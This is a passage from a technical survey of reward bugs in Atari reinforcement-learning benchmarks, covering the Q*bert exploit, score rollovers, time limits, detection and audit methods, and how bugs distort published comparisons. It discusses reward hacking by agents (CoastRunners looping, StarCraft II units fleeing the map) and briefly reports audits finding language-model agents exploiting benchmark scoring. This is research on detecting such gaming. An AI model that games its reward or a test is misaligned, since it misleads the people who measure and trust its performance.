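The low Bowling score that results from clipping accurately measures how the agent bowls. The fault is in the reward that the researchers chose for training, and it lowers the agent's score, whereas the Q\*bert bug raises it. An agent that Hausknecht and colleagues evolved on unclipped scores reached 252 points in Bowling, while the best human score they could find was 237. Their training method differs from the clipped agent's in many other ways, so clipping may not explain the whole gap between the two agents. Toromanoff and colleagues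 suggest replacing clipping with methods that rescale large rewards, so that a strike still counts for more than a pin.

### Four tests that disagree

Researchers could use four tests to decide if points are legitimate: whether the behaviour also works on the original console, whether the reward matches the on-screen score, whether the game's designers intended the behaviour, and whether the people who keep human records would accept it. The table applies these tests to the main cases. "Probably" marks a judgement based on the game's rules, because nobody has reported a direct test.

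| Behaviour | Works on the console | Reward matches the screen | Designers intended it | Record-keepers would accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert: scoring on the blinking pyramid | Yes | No mismatch reported | No | Probably not |
| Q\*bert: luring the enemy off | Probably | No mismatch reported | Its parts, but probably not the cycle | Unknown |
| Krull: regaining the lost life | Probably | No mismatch reported | Probably not | Unknown |
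| Elevator Action: surviving bullets | Unknown | No mismatch reported | Probably not | No registered record |
| Bank Heist: repeating one bonus | Probably | No mismatch reported | Probably not | Probably |
| Bowling: avoiding strikes | Probably | Only before clipping | No | Probably |

The console test is good at locating the source of a bug. If a behaviour can't be reproduced on a real console, the emulator or ALE is at fault. But a behaviour that can be reproduced there may still be a malfunction, as the blinking pyramid shows.

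Comparing rewards with the score on screen catches errors in the code that reads the score. It misses every case where the game itself awards the wrong points, including the middle-room bug in Montezuma's Revenge. It can also miss a score rollover, because the large negative reward matches the drop in the displayed score. The comparison has to use rewards before clipping, because clipped rewards would cause false alarms in almost every game.

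Whether the designers intended a tactic is the test that comes closest to what playing ability means, but it is hard to apply. Few designers have explained their intentions, and the programmer who commented on the Q\*bert bug wrote the arcade game, not the Atari 2600 version. Designers can also intend each rule without foreseeing how players will combine them. For example, Q\*bert awards points for defeated enemies and extra lives for points, and the agent used both rules together.

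Excluding everything the designers did not foresee would also exclude some good play. In Beam Rider, an agent that Hausknecht and colleagues trained moved the joystick quickly left and right to stay between two lanes, where enemies could not hit it. The designers did not intend this, but the trick has a drawback because the agent has to leave its safe position to shoot, and it scored less than the best human player. In Kung Fu Master, another agent sat still and attacked whatever came near. It scored 99,800 points, against a human best of 65,130, without breaking any evident rule. Designers sometimes adopt such discoveries. Rocket jumping, in which players use the blast of their own weapon to jump higher, began as a trick developers had not foreseen and is now a standard feature of many shooting games.

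The record-keepers' test matters most for SABER, which compares agents with human world records. The comparison is unfair if an agent may use a trick that would disqualify a person. Toromanoff and colleagues took their records from the website Twin Galaxies but do not describe its rules on exploits. They found no registered record for Elevator Action, Double Dunk or Tennis, so the test can't be applied to one of the most doubtful loops. The lack of a human precedent isn't evidence of a bug. Hausknecht and colleagues think a person would find it very hard to keep up the Gopher loop, but the difficulty is due to reaction speed.

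Requiring a behaviour to pass all four tests would disqualify the Bowling agent for playing badly, while accepting any behaviour that passes one would count the blinking pyramid as legitimate. Asking whether the game broke one of its own rules separates most of the cases better. Q\*bert normally moves to the next level when the player completes one, but on the blinking pyramid it doesn't. Luring an enemy over the edge breaks no such rule, and neither does the Krull loop, even if the design is poor. Elevator Action can't be classified until someone finds out whether those bullets should have killed the player.

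### Reward hacking as a label

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI systems. It classes some of this behaviour as reward hacking, which it defines as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and treats specification gaming as another name for it. It presents other surprises, such as Move 37, as creative play. Both the blinking pyramid and the Bank Heist loop fit the definition of reward hacking, so applying the term doesn't settle whether the points should count.

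They divide reward hacking into two overlapping categories. In the first, the reward is a poor measure of the goal. For example, agents in a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of progressing towards the end of the game. In the second, the reward may be sensible, but the agent exploits a glitch or a missing constraint in the environment. The Bank Heist and Krull loops fit the first category, and the blinking pyramid fits the second.

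Dharna and colleagues' example of a poor reward, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, resembles the Bank Heist loop. They mistakenly present CoastRunners as an Atari game in ALE. The original account, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), shows a browser game run with OpenAI's Universe software. The agent circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, without finishing the race. Unlike the Bank Heist agent, it scored well, averaging 20% higher than human players. The two views therefore conflict here, because the agent outscored people but failed at racing.

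Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between their categories "fuzzy", and they sometimes classify a flaw by how researchers fixed it. In a set of battles based on the video game StarCraft II, agents learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well. Dharna and colleagues count this as an environment flaw because the researchers changed the area's boundary. If the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving, it would have counted as a reward flaw. By the same logic, the blinking pyramid would be an environment flaw if someone repaired the Q\*bert cartridge code, and a reward flaw if they instead withheld the points.

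## How researchers detect reward bugs

Researchers found most of the known Atari bugs by accident, including the freezes in BattleZone and the blinking pyramid in Q\*bert. A researcher looking for bugs deliberately can start by checking numbers that the software already produces. These checks take little effort, but they show only that something is odd. Finding the cause usually takes more work, such as watching the episode, examining the console's memory or replaying the game on other hardware.

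### Alarms in the reward log

A reward log lists every reward in an episode and the frame at which it arrived. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend checking it for very large penalties. They saw no legitimate reward below −1,000 in 61 games, so anything lower is probably a score rollover. The same check detects a restart that ALE has missed, if the player had more than 1,000 points at the time.

The alarm would miss the rollover of a three-digit counter, because such a rollover can't produce a reward below −1,000. If the counter goes from 990 to 10, for example, the reward is −980. The threshold comes from one set of experiments, and a stronger agent might reach a part of some game with a larger real penalty, so a flagged reward is worth checking before it is corrected.

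Other faults never produce a large penalty. A second alarm detects a freeze by going off after 18,000 frames without a reward. A third can detect a sudden rise in points per minute, which would have flagged the Q\*bert bug within seconds. Counting identical rewards in a row, as Mhammedi and Cohan did for gems in Montezuma's Revenge, works only in some games. In Pong, for example, every point the agent wins gives a reward of 1, so identical rewards in a row can be normal.

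All three alarms need a log of individual rewards from before clipping. *ANO* (2026), which presents a new training method, describes a common setup in which the software clips the rewards used for training and logs the unclipped total of each episode. Those totals are correct for reporting, but they aren't enough for the alarms.

### The spread of scores

The next check is to list the scores of individual episodes. Two clusters of scores suggest an exploit that works only some of the time, as in Q\*bert, and an average hides this pattern. Toromanoff and colleagues report averages over 100 consecutive training episodes, which show typical performance well, but anyone looking for bugs needs the 100 separate scores.

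Scores can also form two clusters without a reward bug. A game may have one difficult obstacle with many points behind it, so an agent scores either very little or a lot. If the scores come from training, the agent may also have learned something new halfway through the 100 episodes. Plotting the scores in order helps distinguish learning from an unreliable exploit, because learning produces low scores followed by high ones, while an unreliable exploit produces a mix of both throughout.

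An exploit that works every time produces only one cluster, so this check misses it. It can also miss a very rare exploit. If the exploit works in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of seeing it at least once in n episodes is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For an exploit that works in 2% of episodes, the chance is 45% with 30 episodes and 87% with 100.

### Points per minute in Atlantis

Researchers can also check whether a score is too high for the time the agent had. They divide the score by the playing time and compare the result with the fastest possible scoring rate. This check is especially useful in Atlantis, where the player shoots down ships attacking an underwater city. Toromanoff and colleagues note that good agents never die in this game, so their scores grow roughly in proportion to the time limit.

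*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017), which introduced PPO, reported an Atlantis score of 2,311,815. Toromanoff and colleagues call this score "almost certainly wrong" because it seems impossible to reach in 30 minutes, the usual limit at the time. Doing so would take about 77,000 points a minute.

The same problem had already occurred with C51, an agent that predicts a range of possible future rewards instead of only their average. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) first reported in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* that C51 scored 3.7 million points in Atlantis. They later added an erratum explaining that evaluation episodes in this one game had exceeded the 30-minute limit. With the limit in place, C51 scored 841,075 points, or about 28,000 a minute.

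The correction reduced C51's human-normalised score in Atlantis from 22,824% to 5,199%. Its mean over 57 games fell from 1,010% to 701%, and Atlantis accounts for the whole difference:

(22,824 − 5,199) / 57 ≈ 309 percentage points

PPO's score is almost three times 841,075, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos believed was close to the most an agent could score in 30 minutes. Their C51 estimate was probably much too low. An agent that Machado and colleagues trained averaged 291,135 points with a limit of five minutes, and at that rate it would earn about 1.75 million in 30 minutes.

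The table compares agents' scoring rates, adjusted to exactly 30 minutes of play. It includes results from *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018), *SLM Lab* (2019), *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). A2C and ACER are training methods that researchers often compare with PPO.

| Result | Score | Points a minute over 30 minutes |
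|---|---|---|
| Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, first version | 3.7 million | 123,000 |
| *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* | 3.24 million | 108,000 |
| *SLM Lab*, A2C | 2,747,371 | 92,000 |
| Schulman and colleagues, PPO | 2,311,815 | 77,000 |
| Schulman and colleagues, ACER | 1,841,376 | 61,000 |
| *Human-level Atari 200x faster* | 1,622,961 | 54,000 |
| *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* | 1,553,222 | 52,000 |
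| Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, corrected | 841,075 | 28,000 |

The top four results look implausible for 30 minutes of play at 58,000 points a minute. ACER's result is too close to that rate to judge, because nobody has established the true maximum and an agent might score faster or slower later in the game.

An implausibly high scoring rate doesn't prove that the game awarded false points, because the episode may have been longer than assumed. Schulman and colleagues don't state a time limit for their Atari episodes. If their agent played for up to 400,000 frames, the default limit in the Montezuma's Revenge experiments, it needed only about 21,000 points a minute. The score would then be correct for a game of almost two hours, and the mistake would be comparing it with scores from 30-minute games. *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* shows how much the limit matters,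 since its agent scored 3.24 million points under OpenAI Gym's built-in limit and 62 million without it.

Researchers can easily set the wrong time limit. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish game frames, which the emulator produces, from training frames, which the agent sees, and warn that readers often can't tell which a paper means. *ANO* caps Atlantis at 27,000 agent steps, or 30 minutes. That is 108,000 game frames, and a researcher who entered 108,000 as the number of steps would give the agent two hours.

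This check can't detect false points that arrive at a believable rate. It also fails after a rollover, because the reported score is then too low. A human record is not a reliable upper limit, because people set records over several hours. The record in Atlantis, for example, is 10,604,840 points, far above every score in the table.

### Watching recorded play

When a number looks suspicious, a researcher can watch the episode. Watching full episodes is slow, since one 30-minute episode from each of 57 games adds up to more than 28 hours of video. The researcher can use the log to find the right minute, and can show the rewards next to the picture to help match points with events.

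Storing the episodes is much easier. Without sticky actions, ALE can recreate a whole episode from a list of its actions. At one byte per action, 30 minutes of play takes up about 27 kilobytes.

Watching the game screen works well when the fault is visible, as with the blinking pyramid or the endless gems in Montezuma's Revenge. Mhammedi and Cohan's screen detector automates this for a single bug. The viewer should check the frames before a reward as well as the frame in which it arrives. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos found that the exact timing of a reward in Pong depends on internal values that don't appear on the screen.

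A viewer can easily miss a small scoring error in a busy game. The picture also doesn't show why an agent moves as it does, so a strategy that depends on an accidental feature of the game can look like good play.

### Reading the game's memory

In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) presented software that turns the console's 128 bytes of memory into a list of the objects in the game, with their type, position, size and colour. To find what each byte stores, they had people and programs play while a second method located the objects on the screen by colour, and looked for bytes that changed with an object's position or other properties. They also altered bytes one at a time to see how the picture changed.

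At publication, the memory method covered 44 games and was about 50 times as fast as the colour method. In a test on seven games, its average accuracy was 94%, on a measure that counts both missed objects and false detections. This measures agreement between the two methods, so an object that both got wrong would not lower it. In some of the disagreements, the memory method was right, because it can follow an object that is blinking or hidden behind another.

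Delfosse and colleagues built OCAtari for training agents, but a researcher could also use it to check rewards against a game's rules. In a shooting game, a program could flag any reward for a hit when no enemy has disappeared. In Montezuma's Revenge, it could check whether a key has vanished without a door opening. Someone has to write these checks for each game, and they will only detect the kinds of bug that the writer has thought of.

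Researchers can also check ALE's score-reading code by using a second program to read the score from the game's memory, but only if the second reading is independent. If both programs read the same byte in the wrong number format, they will produce the same wrong score. The digits on the screen are a better comparison.

### Changing the game

Researchers can also learn what a strategy depends on by changing the game and checking whether the strategy still works. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, created 50 variations of Atari games by overwriting values in memory during play, without changing the code on the cartridge.

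One variation of Pong makes the opponent stand still after it returns the ball. At each step, the program compares the ball's current and previous positions to tell which way it is moving. While the ball is moving towards the agent, the program keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to where it hit the ball. The game stores the paddle's position in two bytes, numbered 21 and 50. The program has to change byte 21, because the game overwrites byte 50 at the next step and changing it has no effect.

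In Pong, an opponent that stands still while the ball is on the agent's side should not be harder to beat than one that keeps moving. Delfosse and colleagues tested PPO agents and at least three human players, and averaged the agents' results over three training runs. A game ends when one side has 21 points, so the score difference ranges from −21 to 21.

| Player | Original Pong | Opponent stands still |
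|---|---|---|
| PPO trained on the original | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| PPO trained on the variation | Not reported | 18.1 |
| People who practised on the original | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random play | Not reported | −20.1 |

The agent trained on the original went from winning easily to losing badly, while the human players did about as well as before. The agent trained on the variation scored 18.1 points, so the changed game is not too hard for PPO. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that agents trained on ordinary Pong rely heavily on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Heat maps showing which parts of the picture influence an agent's choices would not have revealed this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

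The Pong agent won every point legitimately, so it was not exploiting a reward bug, but the method could still help explain one. In Q\*bert, for example, a researcher could remove the enemy Coily before the end of the first level. If the stream of points no longer appeared, that would support the theory that Coily's position overwrites the bonus countdown.

A lower score after a change to the game is weak evidence of a reward bug by itself, because agents also do worse after harmless changes. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, making all the cars the same colour reduced PPO's score from 31.4 to 24.6. Researchers therefore need to compare the result with the effect of a change that should leave the suspected bug intact. Overwriting memory can also create a new fault by putting the game into a state it would never reach in normal play.

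### Replaying the inputs elsewhere

Researchers can check whether the emulator causes a reward bug by replaying an episode on another emulator or a real console. They need the same ROM, the same starting state, and the joystick and button inputs for every frame. A list of the agent's actions is not enough, because the software usually repeats each action for four frames. The replay must also include the start-up frames and any idle steps before the agent takes over.

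If the bug doesn't appear in the replay, the researcher has to check that the replay matched the original episode. A difference of a single frame can change the rest of the game, so the player may never reach the place where the bug occurs. Comparing the score and the picture every few seconds shows when the two games diverge. Exact inputs are much easier to reproduce on a second emulator than on a real console, but agreement between two emulators is weaker evidence because both could have the same fault.

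The hobbyist who reproduced the Q\*bert bug repeated the agent's moves by hand, which was possible because the sequence was short. A person could not do this for hours of play in BattleZone, where the freeze appears only in long episodes. A better approach would be to save the emulator's state shortly before the freeze, find a short route to a similar state, and try that route on a console.

Sticky actions make it harder to replay a game exactly, because the inputs that reach the game differ from those the agent chose. Replaying the agent's choices with sticky actions on would produce a different random pattern of repeated actions and probably a different game. The researcher has to record the inputs the game received and replay them with sticky actions off.

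The bug remains, because sticky actions change only the inputs, not the game code. Suppose an exploit needs three changes of direction, each on exactly the right frame. With sticky actions, the probability that all three register on time is 0.75³, or about 42%. If the agent loses nothing by failing, it has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Mhammedi and Cohan ran their search with sticky actions on, and the middle-room bug was still enough of a problem that they had to build a detector for it.

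### An audit of an invented reward log

These methods work best in a fixed order, partly because one fault can hide another:

1. Save the ROM's fingerprint, the software versions and settings, the inputs the game received and the unclipped rewards.
2. Flag rewards below −1,000, five-minute gaps without a reward and sudden rises in points per minute.
3. Add back the points lost in each confirmed rollover.
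4. Divide each corrected score by the playing time and compare it with the fastest legitimate rate.
5. Look for clusters in the corrected scores.
6. Watch the flagged episodes from shortly before the odd rewards begin.
7. Use the game's memory to test possible explanations, and replay the inputs on another emulator or a console.

Suppose an agent plays five episodes of an invented shooting game with a six-digit score counter. The best target is worth 500 points, and the player can hit at most one every two seconds. The fastest legitimate rate is therefore 15,000 points a minute. The log gives these figures:

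| Episode | Reported score | Minutes played | Lowest reward | Longest gap without a reward | Most points in one minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41,200 | 9 | 0 | 18 seconds | 6,100 |
| 2 | 38,700 | 8 | 0 | 24 seconds | 5,900 |
| 3 | 212,400 | 30 | −999,600 | 12 seconds | 48,000 |
| 4 | 40,100 | 14 | 0 | 5 minutes | 6,000 |
| 5 | 903,500 | 30 | 0 | 15 seconds | 48,000 |

The alarms flag episode 3 for a probable rollover, episode 4 for a possible freeze, and episodes 3 and 5 for scoring too fast. Adding back the lost million points raises episode 3's score to 1,212,400. Its average rises from about 7,000 points a minute, which looks legitimate, to about 40,000, far above the maximum. Episode 5 averages about 30,000 points a minute. The corrected scores also fall into two clusters, with three near 40,000 points and two around a million.

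In the log, the fast scoring starts about five minutes into episode 3 and 12 minutes into episode 5. From then on, the agent gets 400 points every half second. In the recordings, its ship is stuck against a wall with no targets on the screen, and the memory contains no hidden targets. When the researcher replays the inputs on a real console, the ship gets stuck in the same place and the points keep coming, so the bug is in the game program. Episode 4 needs a separate replay because its freeze may have a different cause.

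The agent's average score depends on how the researcher treats these findings. The reported scores average 247,180, and correcting the rollover raises this to 447,180. If the agent had 26,800 points in episode 3 and 53,900 in episode 5 when its ship got stuck, counting only those points for the two episodes lowers the average to 40,140. This may be too low, because the agent could have earned more by playing normally for the rest of both episodes. The fairest solution is to publish both the corrected average and the average without points from the bug, and to report how often the bug occurred.

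### Audits of language-model benchmarks

Researchers who test language-model agents on tasks such as programming now carry out similar audits, either before or after the agents run. Before any runs, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, used an automated system to search ten benchmarks for ways to score without doing the task, and found 219 flaws. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, had language models review all 2,912 runs afterwards and had people check each finding that counted. They found 38 attempts to exploit the scoring and set eight scores to zero, which did not change the ranking. Most Atari checks resemble the second approach, because they begin with a strange score or reward. Searching in advance can find a flaw before any agent has used it, but reviewing the runs shows whether agents used it and how much it changed their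 scores.

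## What reward bugs do to comparisons between published results

Two of the networks that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained on Q\*bert with the same algorithm scored 263,242 and 16,673 points. The higher score includes points from the blinking-pyramid bug. Most papers convert such scores to percentages and average them over many games. How much the bug changes the published result then depends on the baseline, the type of average and the time limit.

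### One Q\*bert score in a 57-game mean

Published tables give different baselines for the human-normalised score. Toromanoff and colleagues list 188.75 points for random play in Q\*bert and 13,455 for the games tester from the DQN work. With these values, the two scores become

(263,242 − 188.75) / (13,455 − 188.75) ≈ 1,983%

(16,673 − 188.75) / (13,455 − 188.75) ≈ 124%

The difference is 1,859 percentage points. Each game counts for 1/57 of a mean over 57 games, so the higher Q\*bert score alone raises the mean by about 33 points. The table repeats the calculation with slightly lower baselines and with the human world record.

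| Random play | Human score | 263,242 becomes | 16,673 becomes | Difference in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 188.75 | 13,455 (games tester) | 1,983% | 124% | 33 points |
| 163.9 | 12,085 | 2,207% | 138% | 36 points |
| 188.75 | 2,400,000 (world record) | 11.0% | 0.7% | 0.2 points |

All scores are small when measured against world records, which is partly why the bug's effect looks negligible on that scale. Rainbow's mean is about 800% when the games tester is the baseline, so a difference of 33 percentage points would be 4% of it. With world records as the baseline and no practical time limit, Rainbow's mean is 24.54%, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points would be less than 1% of it.

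Averaging over several training runs reduces the bug's effect. The third network from the same experiment scored 5,137 points, which makes the average of all three 95,017 points, or 715%. The two networks that did not trigger the bug average 81%. The one run that did would therefore add about 11 percentage points to a 57-game mean, which is still enough to reverse the order of two methods whose means are ten percentage points apart.

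### The median and the interquartile mean

The median score across 57 games is the 29th score in ranked order. The bug therefore doesn't change the median if the Q\*bert score is above it both with and without the bug, or below it both times.

If the bug lifts Q\*bert from below the median to above it, the median moves up to the next score in the list. This could happen to an agent with results similar to Rainbow's, whose original median was about 200%, if its Q\*bert score rose from 124% to 1,983%. The next score is usually close in a list of 57 games, but it may be far away in a small set. Suppose an agent scores 50%, 124% (Q\*bert), 200%, 600% and 900% in five games. With the bug, the scores become 50%, 200%, 600%, 900% and 1,983%, and the median rises from 200% to 600%.

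A median over games also doesn't correct the scores it is calculated from, which are averages over episodes. Q\*bert's score of 263,242 is the mean of 30 episodes, 22 of which had low scores, so it is already inflated before the median is taken.

The interquartile mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. Researchers sort the normalised scores, drop the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and average the rest. With one score for each of 57 games, they drop 14 at each end and average the remaining 29. If they have five runs per game, they can pool all 285 scores, drop 71 at each end and average the remaining 143.

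A Q\*bert score of 1,983% would probably fall into the highest quarter and drop out of the calculation. The bug can still have a small effect, because another game takes Q\*bert's place in the middle of the list. Suppose Q\*bert's normal score of 124% is among the middle 29 and the lowest score in the top quarter is 500%. When Q\*bert jumps to the top, the game with 500% moves into the middle group, and the interquartile mean rises by

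(500 − 124) / 29 ≈ 13 percentage points

The interquartile mean would have risen by the same amount if the bug had awarded a billion points. But the method also discards genuine results in the highest and lowest quarters. Rainbow scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge in tests by Toromanoff and colleagues. A new agent could make real progress in that game without changing its interquartile mean, as long as the game stayed in the lowest quarter.

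Some papers divide an agent's score by another agent's instead of using a human baseline. Fiskus and Shaham (2025), in *Turning Sand to Gold*, added a term to the training objective of several existing agents and compared each agent with its unmodified version. They report mean reward ratios over 57 Atari games and, across all their experiments, improvements of up to 2,427%. There is no evidence that a reward bug contributed to these results, but a mean of ratios is sensitive to bugs that affect either agent's score. A single ratio of 15.8 (263,242 divided by 16,673) would raise the mean over 57 games by 26 percentage points. A rollover or a freeze that lowered the unmodified agent's score would also make the new method look better.

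### How the time limit sets the size of a bug

The Q\*bert bug yields about 35,000 points a minute. Suppose that an agent triggers it at the start of every episode, that the points keep coming at the same rate, and that the researchers correct any rollovers. The same behaviour then gives very different results under three common time limits:

| Time limit | Points | Normalised score | Share of a 57-game mean |
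|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 175,000 | 1,318% | 23 points |
| 30 minutes | 1,050,000 | 7,913% | 139 points |
| 100 hours | 210 million | 1.6 million % | 28,000 points |

With the longest limit, the mean would say almost nothing about the other 56 games.

Time limits also cause trouble in games without a known bug. If two agents both survive until the limit, their scores mostly reflect how fast the game hands out points. Toromanoff and colleagues tested Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN, their combination of Rainbow and IQN, under all three limits:

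| Game and agent | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis, Rainbow | 129,392 | 858,765 | Still scoring |
| Atlantis, Rainbow-IQN | 130,475 | 839,433 | Still scoring |
| Enduro, Rainbow | 370 | 2,333 | 6,044 |
| Enduro, Rainbow-IQN | 373 | 2,317 | 5,147 |
| Q\*bert, Rainbow | 26,116 | 26,172 | 26,172 |
| Q\*bert, Rainbow-IQN | 18,736 | 18,736 | 18,736 |

In Atlantis, Rainbow-IQN is ahead by less than 1% after five minutes, and Rainbow is ahead by 2% after 30. Neither lead is good evidence that one agent plays better. In Enduro, a racing game, the agents score almost the same at both shorter limits, but Rainbow leads by 17% when episodes can run longer.

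The Q\*bert scores hardly change, because these weak agents nearly always lose their last life within five minutes. Time limits do matter a great deal for an agent that has found an endless source of points.

### SABER's rules and its human records

SABER was a response to this kind of inconsistency. Toromanoff and colleagues took most of its rules from Machado and colleagues and added the two on time. The same rules apply in training and in testing:

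| Setting | Rule |
|---|---|
| Sticky actions | 25% |
| End of an episode | Game over, with no signal for a lost life |
| Actions | All 18 |
| Longest time without a reward | 5 minutes, or 18,000 frames |
| Longest episode | 100 hours |
| Start | Same state, with a different random seed |
| Published score | Mean of 100 consecutive training episodes after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames |

The last rule prevents researchers from reporting only the best version of an agent saved during training. It would also make an unreliable exploit less likely to determine which version they report.

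SABER replaces the games tester with human world records, which were available for 58 of the 61 games. On the usual scale, where the tester scores 100%, the median record is 4,400% and the mean is 99,300%. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore regard the tester as a beginner and consider earlier claims of superhuman play misleading. They call an agent superhuman in a game only if it beats the record, and they class it as failing if it scores less than 1% on the new scale.

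Score counters may also have limited some of the human records. The records for seven games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Chopper Command, H.E.R.O., Kung Fu Master, River Raid and Seaquest) are either 999,999 or 1,000,000. Players may have stopped when the counter was full, or the record-keepers may not have accepted anything higher. In those games, an agent could beat the record just by playing on past the point where the best human stopped.

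In other games, people seem to have counted the rollovers. The Q\*bert record is 2.4 million points and the Video Pinball record is more than 89 million. If ALE can't report more than 999,975 points in Q\*bert, as the Go-Explore scores suggest, no agent can score more than 42% of the record without a correction. Toromanoff and colleagues evidently used a correction for Video Pinball, because their Rainbow agent averaged almost 2.2 million points without the 30-minute limit.

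### Rainbow under four sets of rules

Toromanoff and colleagues converted Rainbow's originally published scores to the world-record scale, then trained the agent again under the stricter rules. All four results in the table are for 200 million training frames:

| Rules | Median | Mean | Superhuman games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 30 minutes | 4.20% | 24.10% | 2 |
| Standardised, 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
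| Standardised, 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| Standardised, 100 hours | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |

Rainbow's median score fell from 4.20% to 2.61% under stricter rules that added sticky actions, removed the signal for lost lives and allowed all 18 actions. That drop of 1.59 points is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both follow the same rules. Someone who compared an old Rainbow score with a new agent's score under the stricter rules could easily miss several years of progress.

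These changes come from the rules and do not measure the effect of reward bugs. They measure the effect of the rules only approximately, because Toromanoff and colleagues used their own version of Rainbow and could do only one training run for most games. For the 14 games with five runs, the standard deviation of the median between runs was about 0.2 points, much smaller than the drop.

The mean rose from 17.09% to 24.54% when the limit went from 30 minutes to 100 hours. Almost all of this rise comes from two games. If an agent is still scoring after 100 hours, Toromanoff and colleagues call its score infinite and enter it in the mean as 200% of the record. Rainbow reached this point in Atlantis and Defender. The published scores for individual games account for the whole change:

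| Game | After 30 minutes | After 100 hours | Rise in the 58-game mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 0.4% | 200% (assigned) | 3.44 points |
| Atlantis | 7.9% | 200% (assigned) | 3.31 points |
| Enduro | 24.6% | 63.6% | 0.67 points |
| Video Pinball | 0.7% | 2.4% | 0.03 points |

The value for Defender is probably much too high. Rainbow averaged 18,525 points after five minutes of play and 30,976 after 30, a gain of about 500 points a minute. At that rate it would have about three million points after 100 hours, half the record of 6,010,500, yet it counts as superhuman. Rainbow-IQN's average after 30 minutes of play fell from 49,410 to 24,926 as training went on, while its official result remained infinite. The agent survived equally well but scored less, and the 200% rule gave the earlier and later versions the same value.

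The same rule would limit how much an endless bug could raise the mean. An agent that collected 210 million points on Q\*bert's blinking pyramid would have 8,751% of the record, which would add 151 percentage points to the 58-game mean. Capped at 200%, the score would add only 3.4 percentage points, though it would still count as superhuman.

### Which Q\*bert and Asterix scores can be compared

The next table lists scores for the two games with the clearest problems, one with a bug that adds points and one with a counter that takes them away.

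| Agent | Q\*bert | Asterix | Time limit | Sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machado and colleagues' agent | – | 2,900 | 5 minutes | 25% |
| Rainbow, retrained | 26,172 | 29,269 | 100 hours | 25% |
| Rainbow-IQN | 18,736 | 28,015 | 100 hours | 25% |
| Rainbow-IQN, ten copies | – | 274,491 | Not stated | 25% |
| OpenAI's evolution strategy, best run | 12,775 | – | 28 minutes | None described |
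| Simple evolution strategy, middle run | 16,673 | – | 28 minutes | None described |
| Simple evolution strategy, best run | 263,242 | – | 28 minutes | None described |

Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN can be compared directly because they used the same rules and the same number of training frames. But each score comes from a single training run, so although Rainbow's lead in Q\*bert may be real, the 4% gap in Asterix could easily disappear in a second run.

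The Asterix score of 2,900 also belongs in this comparison, despite its shorter time limit. Rainbow averages 29,269 in Asterix under all three limits, so its score would still have been about ten times as high after five minutes.

The agent that scored 274,491 in Asterix used ten copies of the game and saw about 1.2 billion frames instead of 200 million. Its score was almost ten times as high as with one copy, compared with 3.3 times in Space Invaders and 1.6 times in Ms. Pac-Man. There is no evidence that a bug caused the larger gain in Asterix, and the only known reward bug in that game, the rollover, lowers scores. The result shows that more experience helps, but it can't be fairly compared with the score of an agent that had a sixth as much.

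Readers can compare the evolution strategies with each other, except for the run with the bug. Comparing them with Rainbow is much less informative, because the methods differ in training time, random starts and how researchers chose the final network. Go-Explore's totals of almost a million in both games don't belong in the table, because they come from its search rather than a trained agent.

A high score alone is not evidence of a bug. The registered human record in Q\*bert is 2.4 million points, so an agent might reach several hundred thousand by playing well. Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw the bug in their agent's episodes, but a reader would need individual scores or a recording to attribute another agent's similar average to a bug.

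### Patches and filters

Correcting a bug in one laboratory can make its results incomparable with everyone else's. Suppose that two laboratories train identical agents that each earn 1,500,000 points in Asterix. One laboratory adds back the million lost in the rollover, and the other doesn't know about the problem and reports 500,000. On the usual scale, with random play at 268.5 and the games tester at 8,503, the difference is

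1,000,000 / (8,503 − 268.5) ≈ 12,144 percentage points

This changes the mean over 57 games by 213 points, although the agents are equally good. The median would not change, because both scores are far above it. If the first laboratory doesn't mention its patch, readers will probably credit the difference to its training method.

Mhammedi and Cohan disclose a change of this kind for Pitfall!, a jungle game in which the player runs past hazards looking for treasure. The game ends after 20 minutes. They wanted their search to run longer, so at every step they used ALE's `setRAM` function to reset the clock to 19:59. The game stores minutes in byte 88 of the console's memory and seconds in byte 89, in an unusual format, so they needed a table to convert ordinary times into the right values. They avoided 20:00 and 0:00 because both had unwanted effects on the game, so a careless patch could have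 created a new fault.

Mhammedi and Cohan's search found routes worth 54,440 points on average, but it ran without a time limit, so those points are not comparable with ordinary Pitfall! scores. The clock ran normally when they trained agents on these routes and in the final tests. The trained agents averaged 101,972 points, which is comparable with the 6,945 that Go-Explore scored without knowledge of the game. The two methods still differ in other ways. For example, Mhammedi and Cohan trained their agents for 15 to 20 billion frames, at least 75 times the usual 200 million.

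Nobody could have reproduced the search from the paper if it had reported only the final score. Readers would also have mistaken the 54,440 points for a result in the standard game if the paper had described the search without mentioning the clock.

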